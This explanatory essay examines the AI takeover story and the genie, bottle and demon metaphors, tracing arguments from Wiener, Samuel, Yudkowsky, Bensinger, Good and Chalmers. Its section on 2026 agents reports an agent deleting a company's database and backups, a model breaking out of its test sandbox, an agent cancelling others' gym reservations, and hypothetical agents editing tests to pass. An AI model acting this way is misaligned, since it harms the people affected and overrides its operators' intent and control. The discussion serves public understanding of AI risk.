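# The AI Takeover Story and the Genie Metaphor in Public Debate

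## The takeover story and the images used to tell it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. Fiction writers have told versions of the story for a century, and mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether it could happen. In the best-known version, an AI improves itself, quickly becomes far more intelligent than its makers, and takes over. Storytellers tend to compare the makers to someone who has meddled with a spirit. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the image of a genie to warn about machines in 1949, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, used that of a demon in 2014.

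### The story in five steps

Each step of the story rests on an assumption.

1. An AI becomes as good as people at building AI. This assumes that a machine can learn every part of AI research, with nothing left over that only people can do.
2. The AI improves itself. This assumes that a better AI is also a better builder of AI, so that one gain leads to the next.
3. It soon far surpasses people. This assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, and that it can rise fast and far beyond the human level.
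4. Its aims differ from human ones. This assumes that intelligence does not bring good aims along with it, and that the makers fail to supply them.
5. It takes control, and people cannot stop it. This assumes that enough intelligence gives its owner power over the world before anyone can respond.

Few people tell all five at once. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, came close in a social media post that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. He wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that humanity might then lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The fourth step appears only indirectly, in his plea for more work on safety. His figure of 1,000 relies on the third assumption, since a person can multiply intelligence only if it comes in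 amounts. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* criticises the same assumption, arguing that the word "superintelligence" risks reducing several distinct capacities to one property that engineers can simply increase.

Because the steps form a chain, the whole story can be no more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, if the earlier ones happen, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). At 50 per cent per step, the total falls to about 3 per cent. These figures cover only this one route to disaster, though. ITWeb, though it has doubts about superintelligence, warns that an unreliable AI with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without any ambitions of its own. Keep The Future Human states with certainty that no one would control a superintelligence,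 but it allows that people might hand control to AI instead of losing it, as they do in the usual story.

### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. For example, a single system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software, each as well as a competent employee. Definitions vary, and Live Science, introducing an extract from Stock's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, sets a harder test by also requiring the system to learn new skills beyond its initial training.

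*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, described something that would qualify, a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. The idea goes back at least to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. There is still disagreement about how near superintelligence is. Tegmark told CBS News in September 2026 that people are getting close to being outsmarted, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the same outlet that present systems come nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Their statements conflict less than they seem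 to, because Mitchell was talking about current systems and Tegmark about what is coming.

In the second step of the story, *recursive self-improvement*, an AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build a still better one. Rafizadeh's Arab News column *AI* describes the loop this way and adds that the extreme scenarios remain speculative. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's research ability takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Any number of doublings then fits within two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. If every doubling takes a year instead, ability still grows enormously, but people have time to watch it happen. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* traces the related word "singularity" to the writer Vernor Vinge,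 who used it in 1993 for the point past which the old models of human affairs would no longer apply.

A *fast takeoff* is a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence that takes days to months, too little time for society to respond, for example by passing laws. A laboratory would have gone through one if its best system matched its engineers in March and by May did work that none of them could understand.

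An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe an agent that booked someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The case illustrates *alignment*, which means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, because the user presumably did not intend other people to lose their places.

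A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. For example, a system that solves 430 of 500 mathematics problems scores 86 per cent. Raghavan and Schneier point out that such a score may show that an AI completed its tasks but not how. Their agent, for instance, would have earned full marks on a benchmark of gym bookings.

### The literal genie, the open bottle and the demon

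People compare AI to an unusual number of things. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 comparisons, from "brain" to "the new electricity", and argues that the choice matters because each one draws attention to some problems and remedies and hides others. The evidence for such effects is real but modest. In a 2011 experiment that the paper cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

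Three images recur in the takeover story, and people often confuse them. One is the genie that grants a wish exactly as the wisher worded it. It illustrates the claim that what people ask for differs from what they want, and that a powerful servant will deliver what they ask for. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes the problem mathematically. If a system chooses values for *n* variables, but its written objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the other variables to extremes. Suppose a city gives a planning system 100 million euros to divide between faster buses and cleaner air, but the written objective counts only the speed of the buses. Money spent on cleaner air does nothing for that objective, so the best plan spends all 100 million on the buses. The system does this without ill will,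 because the objective omits the air. Russell observes that if people care about what was omitted, the solution may be highly undesirable.

People who use this image disagree about whether the genie fails to understand. Raghavan and Schneier think it does, at least for now. They write that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, rejects that reading of his own wish parable, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In a later note, he explains that the parable is about the complexity of human values, and therefore about how much an AI's makers must get it to want. He denies ever claiming that a superintelligence would have trouble understanding people. More capable AI should fix poor understanding, but if the problem is that an AI can understand a value without holding it, more capability makes things no safer and may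 make them worse.

People use the image of the genie that will not go back into the bottle to make a separate claim, that the release of AI cannot be undone. According to Galeon (2017), the physicist Stephen Hawking told Wired in 2017 that the genie was out of the bottle and that he feared AI might replace humans altogether. The image would apply even to an AI that understands and obeys its instructions perfectly, once thousands of people had copied the files that run it and nobody could collect the copies. It also doesn't imply that development should stop. In the fuller quotation in Slashdot's *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking went on to say that development needs to move forward, with an eye to its dangers.

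The demon image shifts attention from the spirit to the person who summons it. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes at length Musk's story of a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, but is wrong. Musk's point is that the makers of AI overrate their own safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI takes the word more broadly, to mean a force beyond human understanding or control. Musk's story would work even if the demon were not very intelligent, as long as the man was less intelligent.

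Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A laboratory might find that its AI takes every order too literally and then switch it off, with no lasting harm. Another might release an AI that does just what its users mean, and find that it cannot recall the AI once criminals are using it. The claims also call for different remedies. Engineers faced with a literal genie need better ways to convey what people want. To avoid the problem of the open bottle, they need to settle the hard questions before release. If the summoner is overconfident, somebody else has to check the safeguards, because more of the summoner's own engineering offers little reassurance. Musk called for regulatory oversight when he made his remark.

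"Summoning the genie" blends all three images. The phrase's origin is unclear, and in the best-known version Musk said "demon". The mixture is old. Williams (2024), in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic*, recounts legends in which secret names of God give King Solomon authority over Asmodai, who is king of the demons in some tellings and king of the djinn (the genies of English tales) in others. Solomon also makes symbols that summon and bind such spirits. Modern writers combine the images too. Raghavan and Schneier use the genie to stand for power "you summon with words" and fault the wisher for hubris, so their genie covers both bad instructions and overconfidence. Russell, in the longer text that the Future of Humanity Institute carried, follows his literal genie with a warning that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible effect on humanity. Chess, in *A Demon in a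 Box?*, distrusts all these images. She sets Musk's demon beside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's genie and blames such talk on people confusing ordinary AI with AGI and overstating what AGI could do.

Outside this debate, the genie is a friendlier figure. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans for their best metaphor for how AI works, and gathered nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common, at 10 per cent each. Robots, including the Terminator, made up 8 per cent, and genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 per cent. People who chose a genie were mostly thinking of its seemingly magical abilities. Writers who use the genie as a warning therefore cannot assume that readers will take it as one, although a question about how AI works gave people little reason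 to mention danger, and the answers predate the alarm of 2026.

### The malicious machine and the indifferent one

The Terminator belongs to a popular version of the story in which a machine comes to hate or fear people, decides to destroy them and fights a long war against them. In the version that scholars defend, the machine has a different motive and the takeover happens at a different pace.

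AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces Russell's argument that an AI could be dangerous without "spooky emergent consciousness" if it is very good at making decisions. He adds that the aims people give the AI may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gather physical and computing resources, because both help with almost any task. Harm to people then follows as a by-product. The biophysicist Stock, who does not believe the doomsday scenarios, compares this to the way people destroy a hornet nest without much concern for the hornets.

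In Russell's argument, the danger comes from an AI that keeps pursuing the goal it was given. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* instead describes the fear as one of machines that escape control, reprogram themselves with new goals and decide to wipe people out, and it calls this scenario a persistent trope of science fiction. That is a fair account of the films, but objections to that scenario don't answer Russell's argument. A critic of his version has to attack one of its two premises, for instance by showing that engineers can specify aims well enough, or that a capable system need not seek resources.

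The story leaves out the long war for a different reason. Two sides can fight for years only if they are roughly matched, and by the third step of the story they no longer are. An AI that far surpassed people would have no reason to start a fight before it was sure of winning, and the takeover might be over before most people knew it had begun. Not everyone who fears a takeover expects it to happen that fast. Tegmark told CBS News that an unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots would more likely than not end in a loss of control, and he put that loss somewhere in "the next few decades".

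## The genie, from Norbert Wiener in 1949 to AI agents in 2026

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. During the Second World War he worked on how to aim anti-aircraft guns, and he spent much of his later life warning about what automatic machines might do to people. He used genies and other granters of wishes in those warnings from 1949 to 1964, though not always to make the same point.

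### The essay that the New York Times lost

In 1949 the New York Times invited Wiener to describe "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be", but the article never ran. Markoff (2013) recounts in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* that Lester Markel, the Sunday editor, disliked the first draft and asked for a second. Another editor then suspected that the first had contained some of Wiener's best material and asked him to send it again. By then Wiener was in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT. He gave up the project rather than trouble several people to find it. The second draft sat in the MIT archives until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching Karl Popper, found it. The Times published excerpts in May 2013.

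Much of the essay is about jobs. Wiener expected computers fitted with gauges and motors to run whole factories with almost no employees, and he thought the change could make a routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". Near the end, he draws two warnings from folk tales. The first is that a machine will carry out the request people make, even when it is not "what we ought to ask". The second is about machines that learn from experience. Wiener warned that the more independence people give such a machine, the more it might defy them. The genie appears only in this second warning, where Wiener wrote that it will not willingly go back into the bottle and that he saw no reason to expect it to be well disposed to people.

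In the 1949 essay, the literal granter of wishes is a monkey's paw, from a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, and not the genie. Wiener drew the contrast more sharply in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular book that he revised in 1954. The revised text divides decision-making machines into a monkey's-paw type and a bottled-djinnee type. The monkey's-paw type cannot learn and follows its instructions to the letter, so its owners can protect themselves by studying those instructions beforehand. Careful instructions offer much less protection with the bottled-djinnee type, because it learns and may reach decisions that its owners would neither have made nor accepted.

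Every important AI system of 2026 is a djinnee by this classification, because all of them learn. Yet people who compare AI to a genie today usually mean that it follows requests too literally, which is the defect of the monkey's paw.

### Criticism that arrives too late

In December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal *Science* printed an adapted version the next May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues against the comforting view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

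Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but he objected that the machine may finish its task before they understand it. Criticism of what it did can then be correct but too late to be useful. He compared the owners of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who fall over even though their muscles are strong, because they get no information from them about the position of their limbs. The owners may likewise have a working off switch and not know when to press it.

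Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

As Wiener said, none of this requires a machine to be more intelligent than people. The last step of the takeover story usually depends on superior intelligence, whereas his argument depends only on speed and actions that nobody can undo. If an AI agent issues ten commands a second and its supervisor takes a minute to read and judge the first one, the agent will have issued 600 by then. The supervisor can clean up afterwards if all 600 are reversible, but if the third one wiped the only copy of something, the review comes too late. This suggests making the machine wait before any step that nobody can reverse. Wiener later wrote that he would hate to ride in the first car that steered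 itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

A second argument in the article is weaker. Wiener observed that slaveholders want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek slave who ends up running the life of his duller Roman master. But the Greek had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him. The comparison assumes that a machine would have its own interests too, which is a separate question.

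### "A machine is not a genie"

Wiener's main evidence that machines can outdo their makers was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest such program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces won or lost and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight the programmer chooses. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have best fitted the won games, and continues with those. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the program played markedly better than the man who had written it.

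That man was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who disagreed with how Wiener used his work. He replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the reply's best-known passage, which begins "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel added that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. The exchange reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a page from 1960 on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world.

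Whether Samuel's claim is true depends on what "put in" means. If it means that every move has its causes in the program, the data and the hardware, he was right, and he would be right about any computer today. But his own program was already a counterexample if "put in" means that somebody intended or foresaw the move, because he supplied a list of features and a rule for adjusting the weights, while the weights that beat him came from the games.

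The gap between those two meanings has since grown much wider. Engineers train a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Their training program has the model predict the next word of a text, then adjusts the billions of numbers inside it so that the next prediction is slightly better. In later rounds they reward the answers that people or other programs rate highly. The engineers supply a procedure, a mass of data and a measure of success, and training produces a set of numbers that nobody wrote and that researchers can only partly interpret. Samuel's statement that a machine must first learn from its programmer how to proceed is false of an AI agent, whose users tell it what they want and leave it to work out how to do it.

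A person can lose a game of checkers to a program and still control it. When Wiener wrote that such programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, he moved too quickly from Samuel's inability to predict the moves to suggesting that Samuel could not control the machine. Samuel knew the program would only ever play checkers, and he could switch it off. He was also right that the explanation involves neither magic nor a machine with a will of its own. But his reply does not answer the warning about instructions, because if a machine produces only what people put in, anything they forgot to put in will be missing.

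In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) kept to his view and called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener in his later years had "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged his fears largely unjustified. That seems fair for the machines of 1981, but it doesn't count for much against Wiener's argument, because he had already explained why early machines would do little harm. He thought an incomplete statement of human purposes had been mostly harmless in the past only because machines had been too limited to act on it very far.

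### The monkey's paw

Wiener (1964) gives the fullest version of the wish story in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book from the last year of his life, where he retells Jacobs's tale. An English working family is sitting down to dinner. The son leaves for his job at a factory, and his parents listen to their guest, a sergeant-major back from India. He shows them a dried monkey's paw and says that an Indian holy man gave it the power to grant three wishes to each of three owners, to prove the folly of defying fate. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The sergeant-major was the second owner, and what happened to him was too terrible to tell. He is about to throw the paw on the fire when his host rescues it and, against his advice, wishes for £200.

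Soon a solemn gentleman from the son's company knocks at the door and tells the parents that their son has died in an accident at the factory. The company admits no responsibility, but it offers them its sympathy and £200. The mother suggests wishing their son back, and they do. Then, on a dark and windy night, somebody knocks again. The parents somehow know that it is their son, but not in the flesh. They use the third wish to make the ghost go away.

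Wiener took the lesson to be that magic grants wishes literally. He now expected automation, including machines that learn, to follow instructions just as literally, so he had given up the neat division of the 1950s. He had good reason, because a machine can learn only if somebody supplies a criterion of success, and it will then improve by that criterion and no other. His worst case was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the definition of victory does not mention the survival of one's own side, the machine may win in a way that exterminates that side. People who set up such a game without considering what a real war would do are, in Wiener's phrase, asking for the £200 and forgetting "to mention that the son should survive".

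The tale is flawed as an argument about machines. The wish for £200 didn't require anyone to die. The money could have come from a lucky bet, and nothing about granting a wish literally makes a fatal accident more likely than that. Jacobs's paw causes harm because its maker wanted to teach people a lesson. Anyone who applies the warning to machines has to explain why a machine without that purpose would also cause harm.

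### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 wish parable gives that explanation. It is part of a debate about AI that developed on internet forums, apparently with little attention to Wiener at first. In 2013 a post on one of these forums, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, noted how strongly the 1960 article overlapped with the forum's own themes.

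In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. You have an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that uses a tiny time machine to change the odds of events. It resets time, with a probability that you choose for each outcome, until an outcome occurs without a reset. If you set a 99 per cent chance of a reset when a coin lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, the odds of tails go from 1:1 to 99:1. The device does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre.

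A small calculation shows why a mindless device would do this. When the pump is running, the chance of each outcome is proportional to its natural chance times the chance that the pump lets it through. Suppose there are only three possible outcomes, with these invented figures.

| Outcome | Distance from centre | Natural chance | With a gentle setting | With an extreme setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
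| She stays inside | 0 m | 89.9% | 15.0% | almost 0% |
| A firefighter carries her out | 30 m | 10% | 83.4% | 0.02% |
| The explosion throws her clear | 200 m | 0.1% | 1.7% | 99.98% |

The gentle setting lets the three outcomes through 1 per cent, 50 per cent and 99 per cent of the time. The extreme setting lets them through one time in a billion, one in a million and one in two. The wish is the same under both settings, that she should be as far from the centre as possible. With the gentle one she will probably be rescued, because rescues are far more common than explosions, although the explosion is already about 16 times as likely as it was without the pump. With the extreme one the natural odds hardly matter, and the outcome that scores highest happens almost every time. A device that pushes hard enough on an incomplete measure can therefore do harm without the malice that Jacobs's paw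 needed.

The rest of the parable is about attempts to repair the wish. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could forbid that too, but each new clause only rules out a disaster you have already thought of. A human rescuer would need none of these clauses, because it would never occur to them to blow up the building. The pump also has an "Emergency Regret Button", but its makers have set it up so that you are extremely unlikely ever to press it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

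You wanted your mother alive, uninjured and not traumatised, not just far away. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a neighbour. Any of these judgements could decide whether the rescue is good or terrible, and you cannot know in advance which one will. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the standards you would use, and with such a genie you would hardly need to make a wish.

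That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Stuart Russell's version is more careful because it specifies when the problem arises. He argues that a system that optimises some variables tends to push the omitted ones to extremes. An omitted variable suffers if it competes with a measured one. In the city budget example, clean air suffered because it competed with the buses for money. The colour of the buses would have been safe, since changing it would not have made them any faster. The outcome also depends heavily on how hard the system optimises, as the table shows, so someone who asks for modest results from a device that mostly does ordinary things can leave a lot unsaid.

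### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, which only answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one. His third type, the sovereign, acts in the world to pursue broad and long-lasting aims without waiting for commands.

The Outcome Pump is none of these, since it cannot understand language, and many critics think this spoils the parable. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in essays of 2012 and 2014 that a superintelligent machine would not make such mistakes. Suppose a machine is told to make people happy and plans to put everyone on a drip of pleasure-giving drugs. If it is as intelligent as the story requires, it knows that the people who gave the order would be horrified. Loosemore thought that a machine that could disregard so much evidence about its own task would go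 wrong in the same way everywhere else, and would be too incompetent to threaten anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine that makes elementary misunderstandings is close to a contradiction.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had answered Loosemore in a 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a machine's understanding of what people want is separate from the goal that selects its actions, and that a better understanding helps it reach that goal, whatever it is. Somebody could give it the goal of doing what people mean, but getting that goal into the machine is the problem at issue, and intelligence it gains afterwards does not solve that problem. People show the same separation when they use contraception despite knowing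 that evolution gave them sexual desire because it leads to children. Similarly, a swindler may understand what his victims want better than their friends do, and use that understanding to cheat them.

Bensinger's reply rebuts the claim that intelligence guarantees obedience. It does not show that makers are likely to fail to make a machine obedient, and it does not answer all of Loosemore's case. Makers who train a machine to carry out tasks given in ordinary language are rewarding it for acting on what people mean as well as for knowing it. People can only find out how well such training works by studying real systems, and none existed in 2013.

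A language model now suggests calling the fire brigade when someone asks how to get a mother out of a burning building. Nobody had to list explosions as forbidden, because the model learned the relevant common sense from text. This refutes one popular form of the argument. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling of the parable, claims that a mind that did not evolve alongside humans "wouldn't know what not to do", but training on text has given present models much of this knowledge. Yudkowsky denies that the parable is about understanding, but readers who took it that way had some excuse, since his own side had explained it to them like that.

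Critics go further and say that language models mostly *do* what people mean, too. That is right for everyday requests, and it is evidence against the idea that any gap in an instruction leads to disaster. But for a long time ChatGPT tended to produce rhymes when users asked for a poem that did not rhyme, even though it could correctly say, in a separate conversation, which words rhymed. An older, cruder model that had not gone through the same training on human ratings handled the request easily. So the failure apparently had little to do with comprehension. More likely, the later training rewarded a certain kind of verse, and ChatGPT kept writing it when users asked for something else.

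This is a trivial case of Bensinger's distinction, and it suggests that the problem of the literal wish has moved from users' requests to training. Users can now speak loosely and expect a sensible answer, but developers still have to specify a measure of success for training, and training improves the model by that measure, as Wiener said it would. If they reward answers that raters like, the model learns to give those answers, which are usually but not always good. Loosemore and Pinker were right that understanding would improve with ability. Whether the model also gets the right aims depends on how closely the measure follows what people want, and on how hard the training pushes where the two differ.

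### The agents of 2026

A chatbot resembles an oracle, in that a bad answer does little harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Raghavan and Schneier argue that agents have put powerful genies into everyone's hands, and they give three examples from 2026. In April, a company's agent ran into a problem during a routine task and, while trying to fix it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. In July, an OpenAI model in a hacking test broke out of its isolated environment and into another company. The third example is the gym booking made at other people's expense. Raghavan and Schneier say all three agents completed their tasks, but in ways that went against their controllers' intentions.

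They add some plausible invented cases. An agent told to cut costs cancels an essential emergency service. Another, told to make software pass its tests, edits the tests. A third, handling a backlog of insurance claims, denies them all. They observe that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing to do something nobody wanted. They think AI changes the old stories mainly by making the wish come true faster and with fewer people having to agree to it first.

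Some of the real examples fit the genie image better than others. The gym booking is close to a pure literal wish. The user wanted a place in the class and got one, but in a way that harmed people the request did not mention. The deleted database seems to fit less well, since even the most literal reading of a routine request would not include destroying the company's data. The agent may simply have misjudged what its command would do, as a tired engineer might. That case was dangerous because the agent acted fast and nobody could undo the action, a combination Wiener described in 1960. Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they may become better at fulfilling requests in ways that harm others, since cancelling a stranger's booking took some skill.

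Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. It would correct a fault in benchmarks that count only completed tasks. Computing it will be awkward, because the instruction doesn't fully capture what the person meant, so whoever computes it needs some other record. Raghavan and Schneier note that people have always relied on human judgement to decide what is reasonable, as juries do. A panel that watched the agent could probably agree about the gym booking, but would find it harder to agree about an agent that negotiates a contract or trims a budget, because reasonable people want different things in those cases.

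### The owners of the genie

In a May 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang objected to comparing AI to a genie. He argued that people who cite King Midas as a warning to phrase wishes carefully miss the point of the story, which is about greed. He suggested comparing AI to a management consultancy such as McKinsey instead. Companies hire consultants partly so that they can cut jobs and say they were only following advice, and AI lets them avoid responsibility in a similar way, by blaming an algorithm they commissioned. In Chiang's view, people who worry about a disobedient genie are likely to overlook the companies that own AI systems and profit when those systems work as intended.

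This complaint is fair for much of the modern literature. The Outcome Pump, for example, has no company behind it. But the complaint does not apply to Wiener, who wrote in his 1964 book about "gadget worshipers", powerful men who love machines as subordinates that never talk back. He suspected that they also wanted to escape responsibility for dangerous decisions by leaving them to a device. In the 1950s he had discussed a proposed machine for governing countries. He thought it was too crude to take charge itself, but that people might use it to control everyone else. Wiener also wrote that a djinnee which stands for a whole corporation is "just as fearsome" as one that comes out of a conjuring trick. Like the genie, a corporation pursues a measure that leaves things out, and it has far more power than any employee who might object.

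Chiang's objection and the literal-wish argument can both be true. An insurance company might want its agent to deny more claims, and the agent might also deny claims that the company would have paid. The first problem is a conflict between the company and its customers. The genie metaphor helps explain only the second, which both the company and its customers would object to. The metaphor fits best when people give an agent brief instructions and real powers, and cannot inspect the work until it is finished.

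The genie metaphor misleads people about the remedy. A wisher can only control a genie by choosing words well, so the metaphor encourages users to think they should have written a better instruction. The user of the gym agent had already written a good one. Unlike a genie, an agent has makers who decide what it learns and when it must stop to ask, and the firm that deploys it decides which accounts and files it can reach. The company in the April case could have kept a backup that its agent had no permission to delete. That precaution would have worked whether the agent misunderstood its task, took it too literally, or understood it and disregarded it.

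## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and the argument for an explosion

Wiener's warnings applied to machines no cleverer than their owners. The argument that AI could quickly surpass people by a wide margin comes from I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His argument covers the second and third steps of the takeover story, in which an AI improves itself and soon becomes far more capable than people.

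### From a better machine to an explosion

Good had the idea by 1959, when he wrote in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design an even better one, and an "explosion" will then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

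The famous version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows is only a few lines long:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
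3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often quote this conclusion without the condition, which raises the problem of control. Good was hopeful. He opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so before 2000. He was wrong about the date but closer on the design, which he expected to involve vast artificial neural circuitry.

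The first line of the argument is a definition and the second is hard to dispute, but the next two do not follow as easily as Good implied. A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. If people built the machine, then people can design it, so a machine that can improve on the best design people are capable of can improve on itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, as long as each machine is a better designer than the one before.

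The larger gap is between the third line and the fourth. An endless series of better machines could still improve only a little in total, or improve slowly. Chalmers gives the example of a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, whose successor gains 5 per cent, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain over the original maker never exceeds about 21 per cent. The gains could also stay large while each takes longer to achieve than the last. Good's passage gives no reason to rule out either case.

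### Vinge's timetable and Chalmers's crucial assumption

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge supplied the missing claim about speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He wrote that minds greater than human would create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die. People can test one in their heads, thousands of times faster, and machines would run such simulations faster still. The analogy makes it plausible that a new kind of mind could work much faster than the old kind, but it does not show that every generation of machines would outpace the last, because the step from evolution to human thought happened only once.

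Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he expected progress in hardware to level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, leaving the world with very powerful computers that never "wake up". One of the main popularisers of the runaway had therefore already identified how it might fail, with the design work becoming harder faster than the designers improve.

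Chalmers puts the argument in a form that philosophers can criticize. He uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, which will lead to AI+ and then to AI++, unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue. He allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others.

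The middle stage depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is an easily improved way of creating intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he remarks, better sex does not produce babies who are geniuses. He expected machine learning to be extendible because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

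The last stage of Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack. He also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. It is enough if one ability, such as programming, can be used to improve itself and other abilities increase with it. Whether they do has to be judged separately for each ability, and Chalmers finds it easier to believe for science than for happiness.

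### How fast ability would grow

A simple equation expresses how strongly ability feeds its own growth:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here *I* is the AI's ability, *t* is time, and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* determines how much faster the AI improves as it becomes more able. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

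| r | Months for each successive doubling | Time to become 1,000 times as able |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | about 1,000 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | 3 years and 4 months |
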